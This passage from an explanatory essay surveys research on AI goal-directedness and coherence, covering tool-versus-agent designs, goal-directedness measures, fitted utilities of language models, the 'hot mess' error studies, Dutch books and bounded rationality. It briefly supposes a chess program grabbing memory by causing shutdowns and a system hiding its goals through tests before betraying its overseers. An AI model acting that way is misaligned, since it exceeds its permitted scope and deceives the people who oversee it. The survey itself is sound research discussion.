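Some people also worry that a tool could turn into an agent. The forum post *Tools want to become agents* describes asking a tool for the best plan to achieve some goal with its owner's resources. The AI is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it act. Shah thought that a system can find good plans without pursuing the ends they serve. One critic replied that someone who blindly follows a plan he can't understand has become an extension of the machine, and that someone who does understand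 it could just as well let the machine carry it out. Both can be right, because a planner that doesn't aim for its plans to succeed may have much the same effect on the world as one that does, if people always do what it recommends.

### Designs meant to lack lasting goals

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed that advanced AI could take the form of many separate services, each with limits on the time and resources it uses. One service might design a circuit and then stop. The theorems about consistency don't rule out a system that respects such limits, which concern how the work is done as well as how it turns out.

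Drexler does not deny that people will also build agents. In a passage quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he writes that the importance of worries about agents is "assumed, not debated". The post itself warns that anyone who can build well-behaved general AI, whether or not from tools, could probably use the same methods to build badly behaved agents. It describes this as a problem for every approach to safe AI.

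In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. It could help human researchers, including those who work on AI safety, and act as a guardrail on agents that other people build.

Nobody appears to have shown, in 2025 or 2026, that a system of either kind can match the best agents on long tasks. Bengio and his colleagues argue for developing Scientist AI but do not claim to have a finished one. The lack of a demonstration is only weak evidence against such designs because, as they point out, the leading companies are increasingly focused on agents. A guardrail might also be useful without matching agents at everything. It would need to judge whether a proposed action is dangerous, which may be easier than thinking of the action and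 carrying it out.

### Measuring goal-directedness

Researchers could test some of these claims if they could measure how goal-directed a system is. One place to start is the forum post *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, which argues that a system's behaviour will seem goal-directed if treating the system as a maximiser is *useful*, and not merely possible. This idea is close to Dennett's intentional stance.

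MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness. The measure has three inputs:

- a causal model of the situation, which sets out what the system observes, what it can do and what its actions lead to;
- the system's behaviour, as the probability of each action given what it observes;
- a possible goal, written as a utility function.

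The next step is to work out how a system with that goal would behave at every level of competence, from hopeless to perfect. For each level, the method uses the most random behaviour that still achieves that level of expected utility, so that it assumes nothing about the system except the goal. It then picks whichever of these predictions best fits the real behaviour and compares it with blind guessing. For a single decision among $n$ options, the score is

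$$\text{MEG} = \max_{q}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\log q(\text{action}) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

where $q$ ranges over the predictions and the average is over what the system actually does. A score of 0 means that the goal is no help in predicting the system. The highest possible score is $\log n$.

For example, suppose a mouse is in the middle of a corridor, with cheese to the left or right at random. The mouse can see the cheese and runs towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction based on the goal of getting cheese also gives an 80 per cent chance of running towards it. The average logarithm of the probability this prediction gives to what the mouse does is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or about −0.50. Giving each direction an equal chance yields log 0.5, or about −0.69, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always runs towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum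 for two options. A mouse that always runs away from it gets the same score, because the measure also counts reliable avoidance as goal-directed.

With this measure, the observer can exclude a system's own actions from the possible goals. Shah's robot then scores 0 for any goal that its twitches don't affect. If a system's own actions can count as its goal, every system that behaves predictably gets the maximum score. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very insightful.

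Researchers tested the measure on programs that crossed a small grid beside a cliff. The score fell as they made the programs' moves more random. It also fell when they made the goal easier to reach, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence that a system is trying. These tests were very small, and the calculation may be impractical for large systems. It also requires that researchers can try out different behaviours in the system's environment.

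A low score may also mean that the researchers measured the wrong thing. One forum commenter imagined a chess program whose searches fill the computer's memory, which causes the operating system to shut down other programs and free more memory for the search. If training rewarded the better play that followed, the program could learn to cause the shutdowns without knowing that the other programs existed. Researchers who measured only its play on the board would miss this behaviour.

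Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried a method that is easier to compute. They ask how much more likely a system's behaviour would be if the system were optimising a reward than if it were acting at random. They focus on rewards available in only a few situations, because a system has to plan ahead to reach them. In 10,000 small artificial environments, reward-seeking systems tended to keep more places within reach and to stay put less often.

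They also tested a version of the idea on Llama 2, a language model from Meta. They trained some copies on every piece of each text and others on only one or a few pieces, as a rough equivalent of frequent and rare rewards. A classifier trained on the models' internal activity could often distinguish the two kinds, even on a different set of problems. This shows that the type of training detectably affects a model's internal activity, but not that the models trained on fewer pieces had goals.

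### Whether a superintelligence must have goals

Not every kind of superintelligence has to be goal-directed. No theorem derives goal-directedness from intelligence or from consistent preferences, and a system could be extraordinarily good at prediction without using its predictions to bring anything about. But if superintelligence means outperforming the best humans at almost every intellectual task, some goal-directedness is hard to avoid. Negotiating a contract or running a research project involves choosing each step for its results, so a system that did these things better than people would have to pursue goals during each task. Those goals would not need to carry over to the next task.

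Goal-directed superintelligence is nevertheless likely if developers continue as they are, because they train systems to get results and customers want work done without supervision. A developer could choose to build something else, but that would not stop its competitors. How developers train a particular system and what they let it do are therefore better guides to whether it will pursue goals than how intelligent it is.

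## How consistent the choices and errors of language models are

Researchers can already test whether language models become more consistent as they become more capable. Some offer a model many choices and check whether its answers satisfy the axioms of decision theory. Others give it the same task many times and check whether it fails in the same way each time, as a system competently pursuing the wrong goal would.

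### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models using 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed a model two descriptions at a time, asked which state it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They presented the options in both orders because a model may favour whichever comes first. Here, saying that a model prefers an outcome means only that it picks that outcome more often than the alternative.

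They then looked for a utility function that would reproduce each model's choices. Since a model does not always give the same answer, the function gives each outcome an average utility $m$ and a variance $v$, which measures how much its utility fluctuates. To predict a choice between outcomes 1 and 2, the method divides the gap between their averages by their combined spread:

$$z = \frac{m_1 - m_2}{\sqrt{v_1 + v_2}}$$

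The predicted chance that the model picks outcome 1 is the share of the area under a standard bell curve that lies to the left of $z$. For example, if outcome 1 has an average utility of 1, outcome 2 has an average utility of 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, then $z$ is 1 and the predicted chance is about 84 per cent.

The fitted functions predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. Mazeika and colleagues also tested sets of three outcomes for circular preferences like those of Gustafsson's scholar. A model that answered at random would produce a circle a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible patterns of answers are circular. The rate for the largest models was below 1 per cent.

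Larger models also came closer to valuing gambles at their expected utility. The researchers offered lotteries such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, inferred each lottery's utility from the model's choices, and compared it with the average utility of the outcomes. The gap shrank as models grew, including when the model had to supply the probabilities itself. For instance, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election should match the average utility of each possible Democratic candidate winning, weighted by their chances.

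In another test, models compared situations that made a good outcome more or less likely. Larger models tended to value these situations by the outcomes they were likely to lead to, as an agent does when it wants something as a means to an end. This pattern disappeared when the researchers replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones.

These are all answers to questionnaires, which only partly predict what a model will do. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire at a particular museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60 per cent of the time. A model's fitted preferences can also conflict with its answers about its own values. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but when asked directly, the same model may answer that it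 does not value one country's people above another's.

The format also hides the preferential gaps that Thornley describes, because a model that must answer "A" or "B" cannot show that it finds two outcomes incomparable. Mazeika and colleagues treat firmer answers as a sign of more complete preferences, but an agent with a gap could also answer firmly, for instance by following an arbitrary rule. The low rate of circles is therefore better evidence than the firmness of the answers.

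### Ladders of better and worse outcomes

A utility function that fits a model's preferences over 500 fixed outcomes may poorly predict its preferences about a new one. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether models' preferences carry over to new outcomes that are clearly better or worse than the old ones. They took outcomes from the same collection and had a language model write three worse and three better versions of each, forming a seven-step "ladder". A ladder about press freedom, for example, might run from a country that bans all independent newspapers to one that protects them even when they embarrass the government.

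The researchers checked the ladders by hand and then had another model, GPT-5.5, judge them. They kept 100 of the 146 ladders, after dropping any whose order the judge could not reliably recover. They compared every step of each ladder with 30 fixed statements about other things, 20 times each, with the order of the options reversed half the time. Each ladder and fixed statement together give a curve of seven win rates, and each model has 3,000 such curves. A curve passes the main test, which they call strict monotonicity, if the win rate never falls as the ladder outcome improves:

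$$p_1 \le p_2 \le \cdots \le p_7$$

A fall in an outcome's win rate after it is improved can reveal a circular preference. Suppose a model picks outcome A over an unrelated outcome B, and an improved version, A-plus, over A. If it also picks B over A-plus, its preferences run in a circle. A smaller fall, say from 0.50 to 0.48, also fails the test but may not be enough to produce a circle.

On average, only about 60 per cent of curves passed. The table gives the results for the six models that Ajayi and colleagues tested both with and without reasoning (a chain of thought), and the share of curves with a statistically clear trend across the seven steps.

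| Model | Never falls, reasoning off | Never falls, reasoning on | Clear trend, reasoning off | Clear trend, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

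Reasoning made more difference than size within the GPT-5.4 family. The smallest version with reasoning did better than the largest without it, and the middle version did better than the largest both with and without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a large one, might make the small model more consistent, but they didn't test this. Reasoning also helped Claude Opus 4.6 and Nemotron-3-Super a little, but GLM-4.5-Hybrid did worse with it.

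When models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they agreed with the intended order about 97 per cent of the time, so their failures do not come from confusion about which step is better. GPT-5.4 with reasoning agreed 99.4 per cent of the time, yet more than 40 per cent of its curves contained a fall. It ranked outcomes correctly when it compared them directly but did not always follow that ranking when it compared them with something else.

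The test has a weakness, though, because a completely flat curve also passes. A flat curve is often correct, since an outcome far better than the statement it is compared with should win every time, however much it is improved. But a flat curve is weak evidence of whether a model responds to improvements. At least 22 per cent of Claude Opus 4.6's curves with reasoning on passed without a clear trend, since 80.1 per cent passed and only 58.0 per cent had one. In all six models, reasoning reduced the share of curves with a clear trend. Some of the benefit of reasoning may therefore come from firmer choices that change less, as well as from better ordering.

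### Why a good fit can coexist with reversals

A utility function can fit a model's choices well even if the model often gets small differences wrong, so the two studies do not necessarily conflict. Ajayi and colleagues give the example of a curve with win rates of 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.48, 0.75 and 0.90. It fails the strict test because the fifth rate is lower than the fourth. The nearest curve that never falls replaces both 0.50 and 0.48 with 0.49, and it accounts for more than 99.9 per cent of the variation in the original. Across all the models, the best-fitting curves that never fall accounted for about 93 per cent of the variation on average.

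The strict test also fails a whole curve if a single step goes the wrong way. Each curve has six upward steps. If each step had an independent 91 per cent chance of going the right way, only about 57 per cent of curves would pass, which is close to GPT-5.4's result with reasoning on. A model can therefore be right about most small improvements and still fail on almost half of its curves.

The choice of outcomes also matters. Three outcomes drawn from a varied list of 500 will often be far apart in value, so a model can rank them easily. The outcomes in a ladder are close in value, which is where mistakes are most likely. Finally, the function that Mazeika and colleagues fitted gives each outcome its own utility and variance. The method does not require a better version of an outcome to get a higher utility, and the function can fit conflicting answers by giving outcomes a large variance.

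Ajayi and colleagues argue that the reversals are not random noise, because the models' win rates were mostly close to 0 or 1 and the failures clustered by subject. Models with reasoning passed 89 per cent of the time on ladders about life and species, compared with 39 per cent for personal freedom and 43 per cent for religion. The researchers suggest that the models reproduce real disagreements in human writing about freedom and religion. This is plausible, but models would also reverse more often on subjects where their preferences are weaker.

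There is thus good evidence that larger models are more consistent in broad comparisons between outcomes, but poor evidence that they are in fine ones. Mazeika and colleagues compared 23 models of very different abilities, whereas the most direct evidence against the trend comes from three versions of GPT-5.4. The trend could therefore hold from weak models to strong ones but not among the strong ones.

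Developers may also change the trend on purpose. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) cites several projects that train models to behave the same way when prompts differ only in an irrelevant cue. The ladders could provide a score for such training. A future system might then have highly consistent preferences because its developers rewarded consistency. That would fit Krueger's view that rationality is a design choice better than the view that capability produces it.

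### Human-like choices in larger models

A model can also have orderly preferences that violate expected utility theory in the ways human preferences do. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave language models questions that psychologists had designed to reveal human biases. One pair of questions comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In the first, you receive $1,000 and then choose between:

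- A: an even chance of winning another $1,000 or nothing
- B: winning $500 for certain

In the second, you receive $2,000 and then choose between:

- C: an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing
- D: losing $500 for certain

Most people choose B and C. But A and C both leave you with an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000, and B and D both leave you with $1,500. If $u$ gives the utility of the final amount, choosing B over A implies that

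$$u(1{,}500) > \tfrac{1}{2}u(1{,}000) + \tfrac{1}{2}u(2{,}000)$$

Choosing C over D implies the reverse, so no such function can produce both choices. People seem to treat the first question as one about gains and the second as one about losses, and to take more risks to avoid a loss.

Someone who cared about the experience of losing as well as the final amount could make both choices consistently. As with Ngo's traveller, whether the choices count as consistent depends on what the utilities are allowed to be about. But whoever words the question can influence the answer, which is a practical problem for a machine that manages money.

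Bini and colleagues tested four families of models: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. In each they compared an older model with a newer one, and a small model with a large one. On questions about preferences, newer and larger models gave more human-like answers. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one question out of six, the small Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the large Claude 3 Opus to four. (The other answers were not all rational, since some matched neither the theory nor the human majority.)

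On questions about beliefs, which have correct answers in probability and statistics, the trend went the other way. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two out of ten correctly, the small Gemini 1.5 Flash five, and the large Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten. The same division appeared in more realistic financial tasks. Large models forecast a series of numbers more rationally than small ones. But when choosing how much to invest in a stock, they were swayed more than small models by the visually striking parts of its price chart, as human investors are.

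They tentatively suggest that training on human ratings makes large models' preferences more like people's, while more data and computation help the models find the right answer to questions that have one. If so, a system trained mostly on automatic checks might not have humanlike preferences. A short instruction to act as a rational investor who follows expected utility theory made the models' answers modestly more rational.

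Each family included only a few models, and each model answered only a few questions. The models also date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are a poor guide to the best current systems. However, Mazeika and colleagues found something similar when they offered models $1,000 now or a different sum one to sixty months later. A hyperbolic curve described the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones, while an exponential curve described them worse. People also tend to discount the future hyperbolically.

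An exponential discounter reduces the value of money by the same percentage for each month of delay, so its ranking of two future payments doesn't change as time passes. A hyperbolic discounter might divide a payment by $1 + 0.1n$, where $n$ is the number of months of delay. It then prefers $1,000 now to $1,050 in a month, because $1{,}050/1.1$ is about 955. But it prefers $1,050 in thirteen months to $1,000 in twelve, because the two are worth about 457 and 455. If it chooses the later payment today, it will want to switch a year from now, and someone could charge it for each switch.

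Mazeika and colleagues did not test whether models would reverse their choices as a payment approached, and they left out models whose answers formed no consistent curve. Still, their result shows how a model's choices can fit a utility function better without becoming more rational. A larger model's choices can become easier to describe because they come to follow a human pattern, even one that would lose an agent money.

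### Consistent and inconsistent errors

The other approach is to look at what happens when models fail. Suppose two models repeatedly estimate the same number. One is always 2 too high. The other is 2 too high half the time and 2 too low the other half. Both have an average squared error of 4, but only the first makes a consistent mistake. Statisticians divide the error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

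The bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one, and the variance measures how far individual answers scatter around their average. The first model has a bias of 2 and no variance. The second has no bias, since its misses cancel out, and a variance of 4. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

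The error-incoherence is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. A model that missed by +1 and +3 equally often would have a squared bias of 4, a variance of 1 and an error-incoherence of 0.2.

A system that competently pursues the wrong goal should err in the same direction each time. The first model behaves as if its goal were the correct number plus 2. No single wrong goal explains the second model's answers.

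### The "hot mess" survey

This line of research began with a survey by the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, published in 2023 as *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. He doubted that more intelligent systems pursue goals more single-mindedly, since people are the most intelligent animals and often undermine themselves. He asked scientists he knew to list machine learning models, living creatures, well-known people and human institutions. Without knowing his hypothesis, five people then ranked all 60 entries by intelligence and six others ranked them by coherence. Among living things, among institutions and among machine learning models, the entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

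The survey measured opinions, and the raters disagreed widely about coherence. Part of the reason may be that the question asked both how well a single fixed utility function could explain an entity's behaviour and how far the entity avoided undermining itself. A thermostat does well on the first count because it does only one thing, while a large company may do badly because it has many aims, even if it pursues them efficiently. Sohl-Dickstein also recognised that people might rate a crow as less coherent than a sea anemone only because they understand fewer of the crow's actions, a problem that would be far worse with a superintelligence.

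He also pointed out that an entity can become less coherent and more effective at once. He roughly treats effectiveness as total capability multiplied by the share of it that serves a consistent aim. On that measure, an entity with a capability of 10 that uses 90 per cent of it coherently scores 9, while one with a capability of 100 that uses half of it coherently scores 50. A superintelligence could therefore be incoherent by its own standards and still outcompete people.

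### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), including Sohl-Dickstein, used measurements rather than opinions. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. The models attempted each question at least 30 times. For the science and general knowledge questions, the researchers also varied the worked examples shown beforehand.

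For the main measurements of error on multiple-choice questions, the researchers asked the leading models how likely each option was to be correct, so that a model could express doubt instead of guessing. They then divided the error into bias and variance, using a version of the formula suited to probabilities. For software repairs, they recorded which automated tests each attempt passed.

They then sorted the questions by how long the models reasoned about them. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions on every kind of task. Critics objected that models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty may explain the whole effect. One commenter thought the result trivial because anyone makes more mistakes on harder tasks, but those mistakes need not be less consistent. A hard question might lead a model to the same plausible wrong answer every time.

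The best evidence on difficulty comes from comparing attempts at the same task. Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each science question at the median reasoning length, and the attempts at each software repair at the median number of actions. The longer attempts had clearly higher error-incoherence, although the two groups were about equally accurate. Difficulty can't explain this, because both groups faced the same tasks.

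It still doesn't show that long reasoning *causes* inconsistent errors. One critic suggested that long arguments can make more of the possible answers look plausible than short ones can. The answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions themselves, whatever the model. An attempt may also become long because the model has started switching between answers.

The effect is also compatible with the finding that reasoning makes preferences more consistent, because the studies made different comparisons. Ajayi and colleagues turned reasoning on and off, while Hägele and colleagues compared attempts that happened to be long with attempts that happened to be short. When Hägele and colleagues instead gave models a larger budget for reasoning, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. A larger budget may therefore help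 a little, even if errors are less consistent when reasoning runs unusually long.

### The mixed effect of size

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, their remaining errors became more consistent. On the hardest questions, bias fell faster than variance as the models grew, so error-incoherence tended to rise, though the trend was noisy. Gemma 3 models showed a similar rise on the hardest general knowledge questions, but Llama 3 models did not.

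Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to act as optimisers. They wrote a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function in four dimensions, and recorded 20,000 of its runs. Networks with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters learned to predict the program's next step from its current position. The researchers then ran each network from 4,096 starting points, using each step it predicted to determine its next position.

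Larger networks finished closer to the lowest point. As the networks grew, the error in their average finishing position shrank faster than the scatter around that average, so variance made up a growing share of their error. The researchers concluded that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

Critics objected that bias in a dangerous machine would indicate that it was pursuing the wrong target, but that bias in these small networks does not. A small network that gets stuck in the wrong place may be unable to follow the path, and nothing suggests that it is aiming for that place. The experiment does show that a network can acquire a target before it can reliably reach it, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a capable system would acquire the wrong target.

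### What the measure means for capable systems

The most serious objection concerns the word "incoherence", which the researchers originally used for their measure. In ordinary use, an incoherent agent works against itself or cannot stick to a plan. The measure concerns only the composition of a system's errors. A broken program that gives the same wrong answer to everything scores 0, while a superb system whose very rare errors are random scores close to 1. Randomness can also be a skill. The best strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to play unpredictably, so variation between attempts can't always count as confusion. (The tasks in the study had definite right answers, so this last problem did not arise there.)

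One author accepted that the term had caused confusion and that the original blog post had overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. Hägele and colleagues revised the post and the paper, which now uses "error-incoherence". In the revised post, they describe its relationship with intelligence as "inconsistent" and call the effect of long tasks their most robust finding.

They still regard the results as evidence that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of an unintended goal. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. Another author replied to critics that measured trends are a better guide to superintelligent systems than thought experiments. He also argued that a system whose rare failures are inconsistent is safer than one whose failures all serve the same end, because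 the effects of inconsistent failures are less likely to accumulate.

This is a reasonable inference about systems like those tested, but it has two limits. First, the tasks had well-specified aims. If developers accidentally reward the wrong thing, a more capable system may pursue it more reliably, and Hägele and colleagues worry that consistent error would then dominate. Second, a system that hid its goals would give the expected answers during a test. The researchers would count its eventual betrayal as bias, but they could measure that bias only after the betrayal had begun.

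Inconsistent errors are also easier to remove than consistent ones when a system can try again. Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers to science questions over groups of up to 32 attempts. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size while bias stayed the same, so error-incoherence dropped. A superintelligence with plenty of computing power could do this when answering a question or choosing a plan. It could not retry irreversible actions, although it could check them more carefully beforehand.

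## Probability and the limits of any finite reasoner

An agent that maximises expected utility needs probabilities as well as utilities, and its probabilities can also be inconsistent with each other. An agent's credence in a claim is how strongly it believes the claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. Many philosophers hold that a rational agent's credences must obey the axioms of probability. Under these axioms, a claim that is certain to be true gets a credence of 1, and if two claims can't both be true, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of the credences in each.

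### Dutch books

The best-known argument for these axioms works like a money pump. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and a credence of 0.6 that it will not. If it treats its credences as fair prices, it will pay 60 cents for a ticket that returns 1 dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket that returns 1 dollar if it doesn't. The two tickets cost 1.20 dollars and together return 1 dollar, so the agent loses 20 cents whatever the weather. If both credences were 0.4, it would sell both tickets to a bookmaker for a total of 80 cents and then have to pay out 1 dollar, again losing 20 cents. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. The agent avoids both of these only if its two credences add up to 1.

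The philosopher Frank Ramsey mentioned the danger in passing in his essay "Truth and Probability". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, his remark led to a long debate about what he meant to show and whether any version of the argument succeeds. One objection is that an agent can decline to bet. Another is that a belief can be costly without being unreasonable.

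In *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, the philosopher David Christensen describes a fault in reasoning that has nothing to do with money. Someone who believes that she will eat sausages tonight, but disbelieves that she will eat sausages or pasta, has made a logical mistake. Christensen suggests that someone who is merely more confident of the first claim than of the second has made much the same mistake.

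An agent can also avoid Dutch books without exact credences. Suppose it will pay at most 40 cents for a ticket on rain and sell one for no less than 60, and treats tickets on dry weather the same way. It has no single credence in rain, much as Thornley's agents have no preference between the egg and the album. Yet no bookmaker can make a sure profit from it. Dutch books are therefore a risk for agents that always name one price at which they will both buy and sell.

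### Bayes' rule and the starting probabilities

The axioms govern an agent's credences at a single moment. When evidence arrives, Bayes' rule gives the new credence in a hypothesis $H$ after observing evidence $E$:

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

$P(H)$, called the prior, is the credence in the hypothesis before considering the evidence. $P(E \mid H)$ is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and $P(E)$ is the overall probability of the evidence.

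For example, a stranger tosses a coin that is either fair or two-headed, and it lands heads five times in a row. A two-headed coin was certain to do this, while a fair coin had a chance of 1 in 32. An observer who began with a credence of 0.01 that the coin was two-headed should now have a credence of 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99/32), or about 0.24. An observer who began at 0.5 should now be at about 0.97, and neither has made a mistake. After ten heads in a row, the first observer reaches 0.91 and the second 0.999.

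The philosopher David Lewis gave a Dutch book argument for planning to update in this way, as *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) explains. The bets in such an argument take place at different times, and Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, works through a case. To fill in his numbers with a story, suppose an agent has a credence of 0.2 in rain, and a credence of 0.5 that a match will be cancelled if it rains. By Bayes' rule it should move to 0.5 on seeing rain, but it will in fact move to 0.6. A bookmaker makes three bets with it:

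1. He sells the agent a ticket that returns 10 cents if it rains, for 2 cents.
2. He buys from the agent, for 50 cents, a ticket that returns 1 dollar if the match is cancelled, with a refund if it stays dry.
3. If it rains, he sells the same kind of ticket back to the agent for 60 cents.

In dry weather the agent loses the 2 cents it paid for the first ticket. In rain it gains 8 cents on that ticket but loses 10 by selling the other ticket for 50 cents and buying it back for 60, so it loses 2 cents either way. But the bookmaker has to know in advance which way the agent will stray from the rule, so an agent that strays unpredictably is in less danger.

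Bayes' rule doesn't determine the priors. They must obey the axioms, but a prior of 0.01 or 0.5 that the coin is two-headed would do so. Some philosophers add requirements, such as that credences should follow known chances, but these don't settle what to believe when nobody knows the chances. Plenty of shared evidence often brings two Bayesians' credences closer, as it did with the coin. It can't do this if one of them began with a credence of exactly 0, because Bayes' rule never changes a credence of 0 or 1. It also can't do this when two hypotheses fit all the evidence so far and differ only about the future.

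*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) uses priors to describe a learner's inductive bias, which is whatever affects its conclusions apart from the data. A newborn gazelle relies heavily on inductive bias to run shortly after birth, whereas a robot that learns to move its joints by trial and error relies on data. People get much of their inductive bias from evolution, and a machine would get its own from its design and training. Given the same evidence as people, a superintelligence could therefore reach a conclusion they found absurd, even if neither side made an error in reasoning. This is most likely when evidence is scarce.

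### Why no machine can be a perfect Bayesian

The axioms of probability also demand something no finite mind can do. If one claim implies another, an agent must be at least as confident of the second as of the first. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, consider the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it is a mathematical truth, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. But a sensible person who has not calculated the digit would give it a probability of about 0.1.

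That sensible person is open to a Dutch book. If the digit is a 7, a bookmaker who has worked this out can buy a ticket on 7 from her for 10 cents and be certain of collecting a dollar. If it is any other digit, he can sell her the ticket and be certain of keeping her 10 cents. To be safe from every such bookmaker, she would have to know every logical consequence of what she believes, which philosophers call logical omniscience.

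Even spotting a Dutch book can be very hard. A commenter on the forum post *Dutch Books and Decision Theory* showed that checking whether a list of bets guarantees a loss can be as hard as checking whether a long formula built from "and", "or" and "not" is true in every case. The obvious method is to try every combination of true and false, but 300 basic claims have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No known method is fast for every list.

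Better hardware would help only up to a point. The mathematicians Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every set of premises and every claim, whether the claim follows from the premises. A superintelligence would know far more of the consequences of its beliefs than people know of theirs, but it could not know them all. Harman's point about the blue socks also applies to it, since trying to work out every consequence would waste its time.

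### Making the best of limited resources

The economist Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that a theory of rational choice should suit creatures with limited information and limited ability to calculate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* traces bounded rationality, which means reasoning well given limited time, memory and computation, to this work. Simon's best-known proposal was satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough. Suppose someone has to choose one of seven gambles and wants to win at least $5. If the second gamble always pays between $5.50 and $9.75, she can take it without looking at the other five.

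Satisficing is one strategy, but it doesn't settle which strategy is best for a particular mind. To address that problem, the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian compared several standards for a rational machine in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). A *perfectly* rational agent always acts at once to maximise expected utility, which is impossible in any complicated situation because choosing takes time. A *calculatively* rational agent eventually finds the action that was best when it started thinking. A chess program of this kind picks the right move, but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. A machine could instead first work out which calculations are worth doing, but this also takes time and may be harder than the original problem.

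Russell and Subramanian's answer was to judge the program and not the individual decision. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that the machine could run would do better in the same environment:

$$l^{*} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, E)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs that machine $M$ can run, and $V$ measures how well the machine does in environment $E$ when it runs program $l$. Any machine with a finite set of programs can meet this standard, since at least one program must be as good as all the others. The best program may still make choices that look foolish when judged individually, if avoiding them would take too much time away from other decisions.

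The program may also be hard to recognise as rational. Russell and Subramanian cite Dennett's example of a philosophy department's procedure for admitting doctoral students, and agree with him that the best procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating. A well-designed superintelligence might not weigh probabilities and utilities at each step, even if an observer expected it to.

Limits can also change which actions are rational. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. If two players with unlimited reasoning ability know they will play 100 rounds, the only stable outcome is betrayal throughout. Neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so neither has one in the round before it, and so on back to the first. A player too simple to count the rounds cannot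 plan to betray in the last one. The mathematician Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that nearly complete cooperation can be stable between players with limited memory, provided the number of internal states each player has is less than exponential in the number of rounds. That limit allows far more memory than counting the rounds requires. In this game, a gain in capability could make both players worse off.

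### Different limits, different shortcuts

Psychologists have applied bounded optimality to people. In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) describe a method with five steps. A researcher describes the problem that some part of the mind has to solve, lists the mental operations available and what each costs, and works out which procedure gives the best balance of accuracy and effort. The researcher then compares that procedure's predictions with how people behave, and revises the assumptions if they don't match. The value of a procedure, in simplified form, is

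$$\text{value} = \mathbb{E}[\text{utility of the result}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{cost of the thinking}]$$

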